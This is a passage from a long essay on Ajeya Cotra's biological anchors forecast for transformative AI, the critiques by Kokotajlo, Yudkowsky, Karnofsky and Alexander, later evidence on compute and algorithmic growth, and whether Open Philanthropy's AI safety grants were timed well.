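Cotra wrote at the top of her report that it was a work in progress and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She made it public to get feedback, inform other people's thinking and allow further research. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released it, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux" and might contain errors, and she asked readers not to circulate the main graphs on social media. She also wrote that the conclusions did not reflect an institutional view "yet", which suggests they might later do so.

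Neither the notice at the top of the report nor the release post explains how a grantmaker should use the results, and neither links a date to an amount of money or a type of grant. The report supplied the yearly probabilities missing from the 2016 posts, but not the estimate of leverage they also lacked.

Astral Codex Ten remarked that Open Philanthropy called the report informal, although it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in grants. According to Epoch AI, the results had informed some work on AI governance by 2022, though the evidence was anecdotal. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra discussed how the estimates should shape people's behaviour.

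The most important reader was probably Karnofsky, who was still leading Open Philanthropy. He summarised the method for a general audience in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, and called it the forecast he found most informative. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method could set rough limits on the date even if it couldn't identify the right year. A funder using it that way would have had no reason to plan around 2050 alone.

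## Objections to biological anchors and how they have fared

Critics of Cotra's forecast disagreed about whether it could be repaired. Some kept her method and changed the numbers, which usually gave an earlier date. Others, above all Yudkowsky, thought better numbers wouldn't fix it, because the amount of computation in a brain isn't useful for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. Funders who accept the method can correct it as evidence comes in and still get a probability for 2036, while those who reject it need another basis for choosing between grants that produce results quickly and grants that take longer.

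### What could a trillion times more computation build?

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, published in March 2021, Kokotajlo focused on one input: the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP or less would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The largest training runs of the time used about 10²³ FLOP, a trillionth as much. Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, giving researchers five years to use them.

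He described five things they might have built. One was a version of DeepMind's StarCraft program with a network the size of a human brain, trained on all 30,000 games in a large online store and on predicting text, images and video. Another was a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, organised into a bureaucracy of copies that split up a task, do the parts and check each other's work. Engineers could also have tested millions of designs in very detailed simulations, as NASA had done on a small scale for an antenna.

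The other two projects copied nature more directly. Researchers could simulate a scanned brain, fill in the missing details at random and keep adjusting the simulation until it learned something. By Kokotajlo's figures, one simulated year would take about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the budget would allow ten billion attempts. They could also rerun evolution in a virtual world. Cotra had estimated that this would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a million times the budget, but Kokotajlo thought researchers could need far less if they started with large-brained animals and bred them for intelligence.

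Kokotajlo put the chance that at least one such project would produce transformative AI at 90%, and said it would have been 99% if he hadn't allowed for other people's disagreement and for things he might have missed. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%. Kokotajlo estimated that raising her figure to 80% would bring her median forward by about ten years, to roughly 2040.

Having five routes makes the argument look stronger than it is. If each independently had a 50% chance of working, at least one would work 97% of the time. But several of them depend on neural networks continuing to improve as they grow, so they could easily fail together. The thought experiment also doesn't show how much ability the extra computation would add. Nobody knows whether ten billion attempts at simulating a brain would be enough.

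Nobody has come close to using 10³⁵ FLOP. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) quotes an estimate that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used somewhat more than 10²⁶. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that would be equivalent to a few times 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, still less than a millionth of Kokotajlo's 10³⁵. Yet by early 2026 AI systems could do software tasks that take a person several hours. This fits Kokotajlo's 90% better than Cotra's 50%, though it doesn't show exactly how much computation transformative AI needs.

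### Could a machine learn as efficiently as a child?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued in 2021 that the human lifetime anchor deserved much more weight than the 5% Cotra had given it. Byrnes thought people might work out the brain's learning algorithms and run them on a computer. Such a machine could learn from roughly as much experience as a child gets, without repeating evolution or reading 100 lifetimes' worth of text.

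A machine that learned as efficiently as a child would be far cheaper to train. Cotra's basic figure for a lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP, would have cost about $10 million at 2020 prices, and such a machine would need much less of the thousandfold increase she added. Computation would then hardly limit the date, and the forecast would depend on when somebody found the right algorithm. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the basic lifetime figure, but GPT-4 wasn't transformative. This is evidence that its designers didn't have the brain's algorithm, but not that the algorithm is far from being discovered.

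Kokotajlo and Karnofsky disagreed about a related point in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky's December 2021 defence of the report. A commenter, greghb, objected that Cotra had almost ignored data. Language models could learn from existing text, but nobody knew what data would teach a machine to do science or run a company, or whether anyone could collect enough of it.

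Kokotajlo answered that money could solve much of this. A company that spent $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build training environments and collect data. He also pointed to people as proof that general intelligence doesn't need enormous amounts of data. And he argued that AI would only have to learn one transformative task, so scarce data for a few tasks needn't hold it back.

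Karnofsky mostly agreed with greghb. He expected a newly created network to need extensive training before it could learn as efficiently as a person. He was also skeptical that one task out of many would be enough, because transformative events would then have been more common in history. He thought the data objection was stronger than those Yudkowsky had focused on. He still found Cotra's dates reasonable, because several decades of well-funded work would probably be enough to find or create the data.

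If data had been the main obstacle, Cotra's median would have been too early. Progress through early 2026 favored Kokotajlo's view, since companies kept finding ways to train better models. That progress is weaker evidence about sample efficiency, where greghb and Karnofsky could still be right, because the models improved without learning from as little experience as a child does.

### Yudkowsky's case against the method

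In December 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He wrote it as a series of conversations between himself and earlier forecasters, ending with a fictional speaker called OpenPhil. Karnofsky's reply quotes much of it.

The series begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020, when computers could match the brain's processing power. Yudkowsky had made a similar guess at nineteen. Around 2006, by his account, somebody else used evolution to estimate that producing human brains required about 10⁴³ operations. The fictional OpenPhil can see that Moravec left out the computation needed for training, and that the evolutionary estimate ignored the possibility that people would find a more efficient method of search, which they did.

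Yudkowsky thought Cotra was repeating Moravec's mistake with more careful arithmetic. Even if Moravec was right about how much computation the brain does, he had no reason to believe that a given amount of computation would produce a given amount of intelligence, because that depends on the design, and designs use computation in very different ways. Yudkowsky compared this reasoning to noticing that the brain runs on about 20 watts and concluding that AI would arrive once people could supply a computer with 20 watts.

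On this view, adding an estimate of the computation needed for training doesn't fix the problem. Cotra's calculation needs a number of parameters, a number of examples and an amount of computation for each example, but the first successful design might not have those properties in any recognisable form. It might include a large part that isn't a neural network. Anyone who knew how to turn a certain amount of computation into AGI would already know most of what they needed to build it.

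Yudkowsky also mentioned "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always put AI about thirty years away. Cotra's median was thirty years after her report. Yudkowsky suspected that the method left its users enough freedom in their choices to arrive at a date that already sounded reasonable.

This only makes the date more uncertain, but Yudkowsky also had a separate reason to think Cotra's dates were too late. If deep learning worked well enough, AGI could arrive soon. If deep learning would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, researchers would have decades to look for a better method and would probably find one. Either way, AGI would probably come before 2050. This argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computation, and it is much more useful to a funder than the claim that the date is hard to know.

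### Is the date a limit or a best guess?

Karnofsky mainly replied that Yudkowsky had attacked assumptions Cotra didn't make. He said she had used one expensive route, a giant training run, to set a rough latest date, whatever method people ended up using. New methods would make her estimate too late, but not useless. Karnofsky had made the same case a month earlier.

Treating the anchors as a limit answers much of the essay, because a limit can hold even if AI arrives by a different route. Even evolution's 10⁴¹ or 10⁴³ operations could be relevant to such a limit. Karnofsky thought people could probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had.

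But a limit holds only if the expensive route works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He expected a brain-sized GPT model trained with 2021 techniques to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky didn't defend that exact design, but he thought something not too different was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. Yudkowsky had called this idea tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky described his own position as "tentative and probably true".

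If the method gives a rough latest date, a best guess should normally be earlier. At Open Philanthropy, however, Cotra treated the result as a central estimate, and Karnofsky's median of 2060 was ten years later than hers. He explained that they both adjusted towards later dates because they thought the burden of proof was on people who predicted something so extraordinary, and that he adjusted more than she did.

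That is a defensible way to form a belief, but not a reason to prepare for later dates. One reader pointed out that the burden of proof reverses when the question is what to do, since people who wait may be unprepared if AI comes early. Someone who appears to be Karnofsky agreed in a reply, adding that he often acted as though AI were 10 to 15 years away, partly because leverage seemed especially high in that range.

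Karnofsky was less impressed by the comparison with earlier forecasts. His median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had used the same report to reach medians of 15 years or less, so the method didn't always lead to a forecast of thirty years. He also thought Moravec had done rather well, and that his 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 should impress anyone who believes AGI will arrive between 2025 and 2040, especially since most people at the time would have dismissed the whole idea.

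The data on Platt's law are ambiguous. One reader fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it didn't match the law closely. The match improved after the reader removed every forecast later than 2100, a cutoff the reader admitted was arbitrary. Even if a forecast resembles earlier ones, it can still be correct. The resemblance is a reason to check whether different inputs could have produced a very different answer, and the medians in the previous section, which range from 2030 to 2090, show that they could.

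Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, assessed the argument in 2022. He was most persuaded by Yudkowsky's points that forecasters perhaps shouldn't use biological anchors at all, and that it is more realistic to expect sudden changes of method than smooth progress in algorithms. He thought these points mostly made Cotra's forecast more uncertain, though the possibility of a breakthrough also gave some reason to expect AI earlier.

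### Which numbers were wrong?

Cotra changed her forecast in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her median for transformative AI moved from 2050 to 2040, and her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from about 15% to about 35%. She said the change came mostly from more thinking and discussion, not from events. She had lowered her bar for transformative AI to a system that could automate much of AI research, and she thought training on short tasks was more likely to be enough. The second change brought her closer to Kokotajlo, who had disputed the amount of training required.

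The largest measured error was elsewhere. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) draws on a review by John Crox that compared forecasts with data and projections from Epoch AI. Crox examined a later model by Tom Davidson, but most of the comparison also applies to Cotra's. The table adds a growth rate for computation calculated from Cotra's assumptions about spending and prices after 2025.

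| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Computation in the largest training run | about 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Both combined | about 2.4 times | 10.7 times |

Alexander gives Cotra's combined figure as 3.6, but this seems to be a mistake, because 3.6 matches the later estimate for computation alone. Her error is larger with the corrected figure.

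She did much better on how much computation companies would buy. Her assumptions implied a largest run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and GPT-4.5's estimated total, just over 10²⁶, is within a factor of four. This was not easy to predict in 2020, because it required the cost of the largest run to rise roughly a thousandfold in five years. Alexander considers her close on both spending and the price of computation. She didn't allow for companies making training runs longer, which accounts for part of the difference in yearly growth.

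If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, it rises less than fourfold over five years, while a factor of 3.0 a year raises it about 240-fold. The image-recognition study behind Cotra's figure measured progress in matching AlexNet, a system from 2012. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. AlexNet was impressive in 2012 but later became easy to match, and efficiency rises faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do.

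She made the error worse by assuming that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than the study had found. But using the study's own rate would not have fixed it, because halving the computation every 16 months means growth of about 1.7 times a year, far below 3.0. David Schneider-Joseph, commenting on Alexander's essay, pointed out that the same study had found halving times of 25 days to six months on some harder tasks. So in 2020 there was some evidence for a much faster rate, although it covered few tasks and short periods.

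#### Would the right rate have given the right date?

Alexander argues that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. That is true only if we also raise Cotra's limit on how far algorithms could improve, which was 1,000-fold in total for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithms improved by a factor of 3.0 a year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years and then stop improving.

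The previous section's simplified calculation shows how much the limit matters:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Limit on improvement | Growth in computation after 2025 | Medium-horizon model affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1,000-fold | Cotra's | about 2044 |
| 3.0 times | 1,000-fold | Cotra's | about 2044 |
| 3.0 times | none | Cotra's | about 2032 |
| 3.0 times | none | 3.6 times a year | about 2030 |

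The first row uses 1.4 instead of 1.3 because Cotra assumed faster progress for this anchor than for some others. As before, a faster rate does not change the date if the limit stays. Removing the limit as well brings the date forward by twelve years. The last row also requires the largest training run in 2030 to use about 600 times as much computation as the largest in 2025, which would be very expensive even if chips became much cheaper.

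Crox's recalculation also gave 2030, but it used Davidson's model, which includes AI speeding up its own development. It therefore doesn't show that changing one number in Cotra's original spreadsheet would have given 2030. The two calculations do suggest that most of the twenty-year error came from assumptions about how fast algorithms could improve and for how long.

Critics who looked for the forecast's weak point came close to finding it. A blogger called Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast depended almost entirely on the assumption that computer hardware would keep getting cheaper. Hardware prices turned out not to be the main problem, but Nostalgebraist also noted that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and based that part on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster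 than the model assumed. Hobbhahn also thought the model was overconfident because it used a single fixed rate for algorithms and another for prices, rather than a range for each.

A range of rates for algorithmic progress would have helped a funder even if its middle value had been wrong. Cotra's published result gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. If she had allowed a reasonable chance that algorithms would improve two or three times as fast as she assumed, with a higher limit on total improvement, her near-term probability would have been higher before anyone knew which rate was right.

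Schneider-Joseph raised another problem, which Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422* because he hadn't heard it before. Cotra estimated how efficiently the algorithms of 2020 used computation relative to the brain partly by comparing technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons suggested that human designs were about 300 times worse, give or take a factor of ten. But they would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, however good AI algorithms were at the time.

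They can't have been her only evidence, since she settled on a tenfold gap for the neural network anchors. Still, the objection identifies a part of the calculation that drew very little on AI research. A 30-fold error there would matter less than the accumulated error in algorithmic progress, but it could still move the date by several years.

### Did Yudkowsky turn out to be right?

Yudkowsky's dates are closer to current estimates than Cotra's. He expected AGI well before 2050, and Alexander wrote in early 2026 that serious estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. It is harder to decide whether Yudkowsky's reasons were also better.

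Alexander thinks the either-or argument for an early date was right, but that the possibility that came true was the one without a new paradigm. Deep learning kept improving, mostly in predictable ways, as companies used more computation and better algorithms. On this account, Cotra correctly identified what would drive progress but misjudged its speed. If scaling had stopped soon after GPT-3, as Yudkowsky expected of the basic design, her method would have looked much worse. Nobody has trained a brain-sized model with the exact techniques of 2021, so his prediction about that design remains untested, but the broader family of designs has improved far beyond GPT-3.

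*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit, mainly because of test-time compute. This means letting a model calculate more while it answers a question, for example by working through many steps. GPT-5 used only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, according to the estimates the essay quotes, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement must therefore have come from other changes, and Cotra's model did not include computation used after training.

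Yudkowsky said that this was the sort of change he had meant. He had written in 2021 that even an improvement within deep learning would break the calculation if it reduced the compute required faster than Cotra assumed. Alexander had thought he was predicting a larger change, on the scale of replacing deep learning. If the narrower reading is correct, Yudkowsky was objecting more to how slowly Cotra expected algorithms to improve than to her whole approach, and people who kept the method could have accepted his objection by changing a number.

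Test-time compute can explain only part of the error. A commenter on the reply to Alexander noted that running a model for longer costs money every time, and that on hard tasks it can soon cost more than hiring a person. Test-time compute may have brought some abilities forward by a couple of years, which is a substantial change to a forecast for 2030 but a small one compared with the many powers of ten between GPT-3 and Cotra's central estimate.

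#### Do the bad anchors cancel out?

The reply also criticizes how Cotra averaged her anchors. Nematode worms account for over 90% of the animals' computation in the evolution anchor, and it is hard to see why their computation should help predict when AI will arrive. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

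That supports the median but not the method. Averaging several estimates reduces error when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing. It doesn't help if the person choosing the estimates has no good way to tell sensible ones from irrelevant ones, and two doubtful anchors cancelling out is no reason to trust the one in the middle. The extreme anchors also matter to a funder even when they don't change the median, because the low ones account for much of the probability of near-term AI.

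Alexander's evidence for the middle anchor is weaker than he suggests. He cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. By early 2026 that length was several hours and rising quickly, which he takes to rule out the short-horizon anchor, based on seconds. But Cotra's horizon concerned feedback during training, not the length of the tasks a finished model can do. A model could learn mainly from very short examples, such as predicting the next word, and then manage tasks that last for hours. The rapid rise in METR's measurements is therefore at least compatible with the short-horizon anchor, which gave an earlier date than the middle one.

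The objection that the 2050 median was a convenient number made to look scientific is harder to settle. Alexander at first found it plausible, then came to doubt it, because Cotra had only one major study of algorithmic progress to work from and openly said how little time she had spent on it. One critic replied that she had many other choices to make in the model, and that her 2022 update reached an earlier date without simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress. Both points are fair. Her openness makes deliberate distortion very unlikely, but she could still have stopped adjusting the model once its answer looked sensible, as people often do.

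### What the errors mean for the grants

The reply to Alexander says that the report probably worsened the decisions of people in effective altruism, the movement many AI safety donors came from, but it doesn't identify a grant that would have been different. Most of the slow grants discussed earlier can't be evidence for this claim, because Open Philanthropy made them before Cotra released her draft in September 2020. Her errors could have affected later renewals and new programmes, or made staff more comfortable with earlier choices, but showing this would require evidence of how people used the forecast.

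A wrong median also doesn't show that a grant was a mistake. If a funder in 2022 gave AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, its choice between fast and slow grants should depend much more on that probability and the leverage available than on whether its median was 2040 or 2060.

Cotra's update still changes the answer in the invented example used earlier. By 2022 only 14 years remained until 2036, so a grant with a ten-year lag would be in time for four-fourteenths of the near worlds. Fast work again keeps half its value if AI arrives late:

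| Chance of AI by 2036 | Value of a dollar in the near scenario, compared with later worlds | Fast grant | Slow grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 times | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| 35% | 5 times | 2.08 | 1.15 |
| 35% | 2 times | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| 35% | the same | 0.68 | 0.75 |

At Cotra's 2020 probability of 15%, the two grants are worth nearly the same. At 35%, the fast grant is worth almost twice as much as the slow one with the original leverage, and it is still worth more if the leverage is only two to one. The slow grant is worth more only if a dollar does less than about 1.3 times as much good in the near scenario as later. The example assumes that good fast grants were available, which Open Philanthropy's staff might have disputed.

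A funder who trusted Yudkowsky's argument would probably have reached the same conclusion without these calculations. So would a funder who followed the advice in the reply that appears to be Karnofsky's and acted as though 10 to 15 years remained. On that timeline, a doctoral fellowship with a ten-year lag would have its main influence zero to five years before AI arrived.

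## The defence from tractability and absorptive capacity

The invented example assumes that a funder who wants good fast grants can find them. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI), wrote in 2021 that his team had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as it wanted. If the same was true of technical research, a long list of slow grants is poor evidence about when Open Philanthropy expected AI to arrive, because it may simply have funded the best work it could find.

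This defence could succeed even if fast grants had some value. The table uses the version of the example in which fast work keeps half its value if AI arrives late. It shows how far the quality of the available fast grants can fall, as a share of what the example assumed, before a slow grant with a ten-year lag is just as good.

| Chance of AI by 2036 | 20 years left, as in 2016 | 15 years left, as in 2021 |
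|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 81% |
| 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 50% | 64% | 48% |

At a 40% chance of near-term AI, a moderate shortage of good fast grants was enough to justify slow ones in 2016, but by 2021 the shortage had to be much worse. At a 10% chance, slow grants were the better choice even without a shortage.

### Researchers and founders

Benjamin Todd compared the supply of money and people in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). 80,000 Hours is a careers advice charity whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. Todd estimated that donors in effective altruism had committed about $46 billion but were giving away only about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the total. He put the movement's active membership at about 7,400. He called these figures rough guesses, and said in a later 80,000 Hours talk, *The growth of effective altruism*, that the funding figures could be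 off by a factor of five in either direction.

He illustrated the imbalance with partly made-up numbers. He assumed that donors employ 30% of the members at $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital every year without running it down. In 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 members, that would leave $125 million a year with nobody to spend it on. In 2021, with $50 billion and 7,500 members, it would leave $775 million.

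Those figures cover every cause, and AI safety probably had a worse shortage than most. Todd noted that biosecurity already had a professional community that could turn money into progress. AI safety had none, so donors took longer to spend money there.

However, the shortage was mainly of leaders. Todd thought donors most needed people who could think up, run or evaluate large projects. He estimated that about 240 supporting jobs opened each year, for perhaps 1,000 early-career members looking for one. Many of those members couldn't have done AI research, but leaders still seem to have been scarcer than willing beginners. A doctoral fellowship adds a beginner, who may need ten years to become someone who can create jobs for others.

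Open Philanthropy knew it could help create capacity. Karnofsky told donors in New York in May 2017 that "as a major donor you can create new organizations", according to a transcript from GiveWell (2017). He also said Open Philanthropy was addressing the chicken-and-egg problem of students and supervisors. It had started by paying several senior researchers to devote part of their labs to safety, and planned to fund less senior people next.

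Karnofsky hoped that when very powerful AI arrived, there would be 100 great people who had been thinking about its safety for ten years. No funder can produce such a group in three years. A group that started to form in 2017 would be ready in 2027, in time for roughly the second half of the near scenario.

But a smaller or less experienced group could have been ready sooner, and Open Philanthropy had already tried several ways to create one:

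- **Shorter training.** Its $150,000 grant to MIRI helped working programmers move into AI safety. Google Brain had also shown that a one-year course could work in machine learning, with a residency it started in 2016.
- **Direct hiring.** Its $705,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative paid for machine learning researchers who already had the skills.
- **New organisations.** CSET hired dozens of people within a few years, because its director and other founding staff already had long careers in government.

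The first two grants together cost about a seventh as much as the three classes of doctoral fellows. Open Philanthropy could clearly have spent more on such projects, but we don't know how far those projects could have grown, because short courses need teachers and new organisations need founders. Todd gave the kind of person who could found CSET as one example of the people the movement lacked.

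Fast projects can also build capacity while they produce results. Forethought argued that work aimed at early AI arrival dates creates a research community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. On this view, someone who spends two years on experiments also gets two years of training, so the trade-off between doing research and growing the field is smaller than it looks.

At least one very good fast project existed in 2017. Karnofsky told the New York audience about a forthcoming paper in which researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking a person which of two video clips looked better. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. But Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the paper. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy couldn't make grants to Google's labs, so it couldn't fund some of the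 best fast research. This is a better defence of Open Philanthropy than the claim that there was no good fast research to do.

Karnofsky gave another explanation for the shortage in an August 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought Open Philanthropy was held back largely because so few people saw the world as it did. It had made very large decisions about money and talent based on informal conversations and shared documents, with no written case that a sceptic could examine. Its technical reports and his own essays on "the most important century" were meant to provide that written case.

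Open Philanthropy was partly responsible for this part of the shortage. A clear public argument takes a few years of staff time and can attract people who don't need a new doctorate. Karnofsky published his two posts in 2016, but he didn't expect them to convince many readers, and the fuller argument took another five years.

### Grantmakers

Open Philanthropy had about 20 staff across all its causes in May 2017. By Todd's account, its giving had grown from about $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. It then chose to hold giving steady for several years while it reviewed its progress and hired. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* records a 2019 goal of well over $100 million across AI and five other programmes, which it met. So the plateau wasn't only due to what applicants had to offer.

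Cotra said in early 2021 that by 2018 and early 2019 Open Philanthropy was deciding which causes should receive most of its future growth. AI timelines seemed to her the most urgent factual question that could change the budget. The biological anchors report was therefore meant to inform spending, though it doesn't explain how.

The research took time, and each year of waiting used up a twentieth of the time available in the near scenario. In early 2021 Cotra was still estimating the risk reduction from the "last long-termist dollar", the least valuable dollar a funder expects to spend on protecting the long-term future. Without that estimate, Open Philanthropy couldn't easily tell whether a mediocre fast grant was better than saving the money.

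More grantmakers would have helped. Todd thought that one extra grantmaker could easily make millions of dollars in additional grants possible, far more than the cost of a salary. But hiring quickly can lead to bad appointments, and a bad grantmaker with a large budget can do real damage. Todd also pointed out that these bottlenecks matter more to funders who see a reason for urgency, because a patient funder can leave the money invested. A funder who gave the near scenario a high probability should therefore have accepted more of the risks of growing quickly.

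Open Philanthropy could also have delegated more. It already had a guideline that let programme officers make about 10% of their grants largely on trust, without persuading Karnofsky and Tuna of each one, and it could have raised that share for small projects of a year or two. It could have given more money to other grantmakers, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, although that fund depended on volunteers and couldn't have grown quickly either. The shortage of grantmakers is the weakest part of the defence, because Open Philanthropy had more control over it than over the supply of researchers.

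### Policies that might do harm

Muehlhauser's account of Open Philanthropy's governance grants, published in late 2020, begins with a grant that got results very quickly. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. One of its reports, by Ash Carter and others, warned that nobody could assume the Soviet arsenal would stay under control. Carter briefed the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar shortly before publication, and they introduced a bill later that year. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated about 7,600 nuclear warheads.

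A policy grant can therefore produce results within months. But this one depended on experts who already understood nuclear weapons and senators who already had influence. That capacity had taken decades to build, and AI governance had very little like it.

The senators also knew what they were trying to achieve, whereas Muehlhauser found it hard to identify "intermediate goals" in AI that would clearly improve the outcome. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, but they might also shift development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress in AI might make politics more cooperative through economic growth, or it might leave too little time for safety work.

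He showed why this matters with a calculation. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its average value falls to 20 units. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but the cost per expected unit of net benefit doubles from $25,000 to $50,000.

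In the invented example, if fast work is worth half as much, the slow grant is better with 20 years left unless near-term AI is certain, and with 15 years left the fast grant is better only if the probability of near-term AI is above 47%. If Muehlhauser's numbers were typical of fast policy grants, Open Philanthropy had a strong reason to avoid such grants even if it expected AI fairly soon.

Slow grants can also do harm, contrary to the assumption behind that argument. A student trained in AI safety may go on to make AI more powerful, and a policy institute may recommend the wrong rule. If the same risk halves the value of both grants, the fast one is again better at any probability above one in six with 20 years left. Muehlhauser also wrote that he had met this problem more often in governance than in grants to machine learning researchers for technical safety work, so the problem does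 little to explain a lack of fast technical grants.

Waiting had not made the right policies much clearer. By 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people and had found very little agreement, perhaps less than a few years earlier. A reader with experience in long-term government planning replied that hardly anyone had tried the standard methods for setting such goals. The reader proposed making sure influential decision-makers were well prepared, for instance by establishing clear responsibility for AI in military purchasing. Muehlhauser answered that a fair amount of unpublished work had been done, but it had usually failed to persuade people who didn't already agree with it. Some of them thought such goals were harmless but not very important.

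If several years of discussion don't reduce the uncertainty, a funder can't assume that a later, better-trained field will know what to do. Muehlhauser still advised many people to build credibility over years of service so they could act once the right policies were clearer. He guessed that the decisive period for AI, if it came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. The start of that range was only four years away, so his advice suited most of the range but not the earliest years.

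His list of grants also suggests that opportunities depended on more than agreement about policy. Counting only those he judged to be more than 90% about governance gives these totals:

| Year | Grants mainly for AI governance |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 |
| 2016 | 1 |
| 2017 | 3 |
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 14 |

The only grant in 2019 was CSET's $55 million, so the amount of money didn't rise as the number of grants did. Muehlhauser attributed the large changes in annual spending partly to staff time and especially to which opportunities happened to exist and be discovered. More staff time could explain much of the jump in the number of grants in 2020, since grantmakers find more opportunities when they spend more time searching.

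Earlier grants had also created some of the later opportunities. Open Philanthropy funded Allan Dafoe at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, and supported GovAI, the AI governance group at Oxford, in 2020. Dafoe was already an established academic, so getting from the first grant to the GovAI grant took about three years instead of ten. The grants that created opportunities could also be small. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, $24,350 to explore AI governance projects it might do.

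### New opportunities in 2021

In 2021, funders gained several good options for grants that could produce results soon. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. Redwood Research, a new group that ran safety experiments on language models, received about $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy, more than all three fellowship classes had received combined. In October, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for safety projects that worked with deep learning systems, offering up to $1 million for up to two years. It spent about $80 million on AI risk that year, twice its 2017 total, which included the large grant to OpenAI.

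This partly supports the patient approach. Buck Shlegeris, a co-founder of Redwood, had worked at MIRI, which had received more than half of the slow-grant money counted earlier. Christiano had come from OpenAI, which had received the largest fast grant. So earlier funding had gone to the places where the new founders gained experience, although neither came through the doctoral fellowships.

AI had also improved. One of Redwood's first projects trained a language model to continue stories without anyone in them getting hurt. No language model in 2016 could write stories well enough for that experiment, however much a funder offered to pay. Karnofsky had argued in 2017 that safety research would become more tractable as powerful AI got closer, and he was right about this sort of work.

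However, some of these opportunities could have come earlier. The Future of Life Institute had held a call for proposals in 2015, and Open Philanthropy had designed one of its own by 2017. The Alignment Research Center began mainly with theoretical work, which did not need large language models. Christiano was already advising Open Philanthropy in 2017, so it didn't have to wait for a fellowship to train him. But leaving OpenAI earlier would have taken him away from the work on learning from human preferences that he led there. The new centre is evidence that a good organisation could start quickly, but it was tiny at first, so it is not evidence that such organisations could absorb much money.

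The shortage seems real but partly avoidable. It is a better defence of the technical grants of 2016 to 2018, when there were few people to hire and only weak systems to study, than of the plateau in 2019 and 2020. By then Open Philanthropy had had several years to train grantmakers and look for founders.

### A model of how fast to spend

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate how quickly funders should have been spending. Their model has one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over the people who develop and regulate AI, and the rest earns a return. Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is. The probability that things go well if AGI arrives that year rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The best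 spending schedule maximizes the probability of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI, with later success counting slightly less.

The simplest part of the model describes how research grows:

growth in research per year = (money spent)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

The exponent represents diminishing returns. Doubling the money produces 1.23 times as much new research, and ten times the money produces about twice as much. Returns to influence diminish even faster, with an exponent of 0.2, and half of any influence disappears in about 2.8 years unless the funder renews it.

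The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Users can set about 40 inputs. Cook supplied the default values and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

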